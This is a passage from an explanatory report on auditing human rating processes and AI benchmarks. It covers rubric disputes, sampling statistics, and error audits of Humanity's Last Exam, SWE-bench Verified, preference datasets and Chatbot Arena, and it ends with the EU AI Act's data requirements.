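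The workers in MicroTalk and Cicero argued as equals. A rater who disagrees with a reviewer may give in because the reviewer's decision affects their pay, even if they still think they are right. The gains from discussion between raters may therefore not carry over to appeals. Both studies also measured only the accuracy of the answers and didn't train a model on them, so they can't show whether settling disputes this way leads to better models.

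### What disputes reveal about the rubric

Disputes can show that the rubric is at fault. HumanSignal gives the example of a prompt that asks for "a handful of ideas". Reviewers may disagree about how many that is, and raters will get inconsistent grades until someone in charge decides.

Suppose a project has 200 rejections in a month, and raters contest 60 of them:

| Criterion | Rejections | Contested | Overturned |
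|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are correct | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| Format matches the request | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Answer gives "a handful" of ideas | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Tone is polite | 50 | 8 | 2 |

The "handful" criterion accounts for 20% of all rejections but 24 of the 30 that were overturned, compared with about 6 if they were spread evenly. The wording is probably unclear, but the developer should also check who made those 24 rejections. If 20 came from one reviewer, that person's reading of the rubric is a more likely cause. If they came from many reviewers and affected many raters, the developer should define "a handful", perhaps as three to five, and retraining the raters would waste money.

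The new definition should also apply to the 10 rejections that nobody contested and to answers that reviewers had already accepted. Otherwise, only the raters who complained would benefit, and the dataset would still contain labels based on different standards.

In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), the purpose of the discussion is to write such rules. Software finds cases where disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. Group members judge each case alone, then the group compares reasons and writes a guideline for similar future cases.

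Raters have a reason to contest a rubric that is too strict, but hardly any reason to report one that is too lenient, because they get paid for the work it lets through. To find the errors that disputes miss, the developer has to recheck a random sample of approved items.

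## How are rating processes audited, and what have audits found?

An audit is a check of a rating process or its data by people who did not produce them. The table shows what auditors can examine.

| What auditors examine | What they do | What they can't learn this way |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Re-rate a sample of items | Why raters made the errors |
| Process | Read the instructions, pay rules, rejections and appeal records, and find out who did the rating | How many labels are wrong |
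| Consequences | Correct the data, then retrain the model or recalculate the ranking | Whether the corrections are right |

Fairwork's assessment of Appen, for example, examined the process but not the labels.

### Checking a sample of labels

Take a developer with 50,000 yes-or-no labels. An auditor draws 200 at random and finds that 12 are wrong, an error rate of 6%. Another 200 labels would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor should report a range. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

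(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.06, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 3.5% to 10.2%. Checking 800 labels and finding the same share of errors would narrow the range to between 4.6% and 7.9%. The size of the dataset hardly affects the range as long as the sample is a small part of it.

A random sample may include too few items from a category that matters. If 5,000 of the labels, or 10%, are medical, a random sample of 200 will include only about 20 of them. In stratified sampling, the auditor decides in advance how many items to check from each category. Suppose the auditor checks 100 medical labels and 100 general ones, and finds 20 and 3 errors. Weighting each category by its share of all labels gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.7%. Dividing all 23 errors by 200 would give 11.5%, which is too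 high because medical labels make up half the sample but only 10% of all labels.

Auditors should rate each item before they see the original label, since seeing it can sway them just as it sways reviewers. But auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor's mistakes on yes-or-no labels are independent of the rater's, then:

real error rate = (share of disagreements − auditor's error rate) / (1 − 2 × auditor's error rate)

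If the 12 "errors" were only disagreements with an auditor who is wrong 5% of the time, the real error rate would be about 1.1%, and about ten of them would be the auditor's mistakes. If a third person settles each disagreement, most of these false alarms are removed, but items that both the rater and the auditor got wrong will still be missed.

For questions of opinion, the auditor needs several people per item to learn whether the original label was unusual.

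### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Experts wrote the questions and answers, and other experts reviewed them. A program marks every model's responses against those answers, so a wrong answer in the key distorts scores just as a wrong gold item does.

To collect questions for *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Contributors first had to try their question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right. About 13,000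 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, but didn't have to verify every solution in full. An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a five-minute limit on checking the contributor's reasoning.

Like Outlier's rule of paying only for maths questions that the model couldn't solve quickly, this filter favours questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. An honest mistake can get through because the contributor sees the best models fail, which looks like success, and a reviewer with five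 minutes may not find the error.

### The 2025 audit and the reply

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

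FutureHouse looked at every question of this type, so the main concern is the auditors' own mistakes rather than sampling error, because an AI agent can misread a paper and a published paper can be wrong. The figure also doesn't apply to the whole exam, since chemistry, biology and medicine make up only 18% of the questions.

Before releasing the exam, the maintainers had run their own audits, in which students from leading US universities solved a sample of questions in full. The maintainers used the first round to find common kinds of bad question and remove or revise similar ones, then audited a new sample. After the FutureHouse audit, they also reported a review of biology, chemistry and health questions.

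| Check | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' audits before release | 200 per round in the published paper, 300 in the earlier version | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted |
| Maintainers' review, several reviewers | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed |
| The same review, counting any single objection | The same subset | 25% disputed |

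The maintainers argue that the last two rows explain much of the gap between their figures and FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer from an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Counting any single objection does produce false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound answers independently, at least one will object to about 14% of them.

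But the maintainers' procedure could undercount errors. In the audits before release, organisers, auditors and the question's author discussed each suspected error until they agreed, and an author with a prize and a publication at stake has a reason to defend a wrong answer. Even by the lower figure, experts dispute more than one in six answers in these fields.

The maintainers also say that some outside reviewers misunderstood the questions and looked for sources to support an open-ended answer when they should have picked the most plausible option. This can apply only to multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. The maintainers add that some answers are hard to find in the literature because they come from contributors' own experiments. That may be true, but it means reviewers and auditors cannot easily tell such answers from mistakes.

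After the release, the maintainers paid people to report errors and removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly.

### Did correcting the exam change the ranking?

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models each attempted the question eight times, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a third group chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

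The 1,143 answers were not necessarily all wrong, because many of the problems were in the explanations, which don't affect a model's score. Some corrections are also debatable. For example, one question was about a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. Contributors had to say how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because different calculations on a graphics chip give slightly different results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but the contributor may have been describing what happens on real hardware.

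The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after correcting them. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
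| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model scored 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam, but the overall ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken. The errors therefore mattered most to anyone using the scores to judge how close models were to human experts. They also exaggerated some differences between models. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max on the original exam but only 1.8 behind on the corrected one.

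The size of the gains is less certain. AI models helped find the errors and suggest corrections. If the experts relied on those suggestions, the new answers will match the answers models tend to produce. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, though Qwen3-Max gained less than most of the other models.

Zhai and colleagues also found that errors in a question or its answer were associated with models' confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's confidence calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after correction. An auditor looking for errors could therefore start with the questions on which a confident model was marked wrong, though the share of errors among those questions would not be an estimate for the whole exam.

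### SWE-bench Verified: errors that survived a careful review

SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real fault in open-source Python software and judges the model's fix by running a set of tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the problems, as it explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either count. This removed 68% of the problems, and OpenAI picked the 500 for SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

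In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct fixes. Most of the flawed tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and others checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the description. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

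The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, and a flawed test makes failure more likely. The 82 problems found to be flawed are 16.4% of the 500. If 5% of the 362 unaudited problems are also flawed, the total is about 20%, but estimating the true figure would require auditing a random sample of them. Some problems that models solve may be flawed too, because a model can pass a flawed test by remembering the original fix from its training data.

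The developers in 2024 probably missed these flaws because they had to imagine which other fixes might be valid. Someone who has just read the original fix can easily overlook that a test depends on a name that appears only in that fix. By 2026, strong models had produced many fixes that failed the tests, and auditors could check whether any of them were correct.

Errors in a benchmark also matter more as models improve. Suppose 80 of 500 problems are flawed and models always fail those. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 290 problems, of which 28% are flawed. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails 101, of which 79% are flawed. Most of the better model's failures are therefore due to errors in the benchmark, but there are also fewer failures to check.

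### Audits of preference datasets

Preference labels are harder to audit because many have no right answer. In Wu's choice-blindness study, the 50 participants agreed with the original labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, only 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and raters had agreed with each other 63% of the time. The labels that Wu's participants disagreed with aren't necessarily wrong. If the participants and the original raters each independently chose the more popular answer in a pair 67% of the time, they would agree about 56% of the time.

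*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the content of the same dataset, partly by hand, and trained models on it. The researchers concluded that the dataset's flawed definition of harmlessness and its quality problems can make models' safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. Re-rating a sample of labels would not have shown this, because the problem lies partly in what the raters were asked to judge.

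An auditor can also examine how the labels affect a reward model. In Wu's experiment, accuracy barely fell when 10% of labels were wrong, so it is a poor guide to label quality. A more sensitive check is to compare the reward model with one trained on clean labels and count how often they prefer different answers. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model in Wu's experiment reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. Its scores also became more closely tied to answer length as the labels got worse, and a model trained on labels with no information still tended to score longer answers higher. This comparison requires clean labels, however, and a developer who had them would normally just train on those.

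The UltraFeedback bug led to a rare case of retraining on corrected data. The labels came from GPT-4, but the same kind of processing error could affect human labels. Argilla, a data-labelling company that found the bug, used its corrected version of the data to train a model called Notus in much the same way as an existing model, Zephyr. Notus scored 91.4% on the benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34. The differences are small, given that the correction changed the preferred answer in almost half of the examples. Many of the changes may have been between answers of similar quality, and both benchmarks use AI judges, which could miss an improvement that people would notice.

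### The Leaderboard Illusion

An audit of a leaderboard has to cover which models its operator shows to voters as well as the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena and concluded that its rules favoured a few large companies, even without any of the vote manipulation described earlier. Their main findings were that:

- Companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.
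- Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them.
- Training on data from the site could more than double a model's win rate on a related automated benchmark.

Private testing can help a company even if the model versions it tests are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

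LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any company could submit models for testing, that its policy on this was public, and that it published a score only for the version a company released. It also disputed some of the figures and how the researchers had simulated the effect of private testing. Collecting new votes after a company chooses which version to release would remove the part of its advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking the version whose style voters like best. That second advantage is open mainly to companies that can afford to build many versions. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they too had an interest in the result.

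The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 also showed that the rule about released versions could fail. Meta's entry, which ranked second, was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also changed its own policies and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers.

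### What outsiders can see

Outsiders could audit HLE because its maintainers had published the questions, answers and explanations. Outsiders can also re-rate a public preference dataset, but they usually can't examine the process behind it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, such datasets contain the prompts, the answers, the raters' choices and often the time of each choice. Rater IDs are less reliably available, and without them an auditor can't tell whether 500 strange labels came from one careless person or from 500 people with unusual taste. The datasets usually lack records of raters' workload, breaks and what else they had seen, as well as logs of how the platform assigned tasks.

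Developers publish even less about the private data behind their main products. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported how many contractors it had hired, how it had screened them and how often they agreed. But its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions "human trainers" only as one of several sources of training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, lists the work that raters do (choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave) and says that Anthropic uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions. It doesn't give the number of raters, their pay or their rate of agreement, so outsiders can't check the commitment.

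Developers have reasons for this secrecy. Rating instructions can reveal what a company is working on, and publishing gold items would make them useless. Neither reason applies to aggregate figures such as the number of raters, the median pay or the share of rejections that raters overturned on appeal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 10 requires providers to follow suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and describe their labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation.

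These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

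The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a required number of raters for each item, and it doesn't give raters a right to appeal. Regulators can demand the technical documentation, but providers don't have to publish it. A general-purpose chatbot model isn't automatically high-risk. Its developer has had separate duties since August 2025. These include keeping a record for regulators of how it obtained, selected and cleaned its data, and publishing a summary of what it trained the model on.
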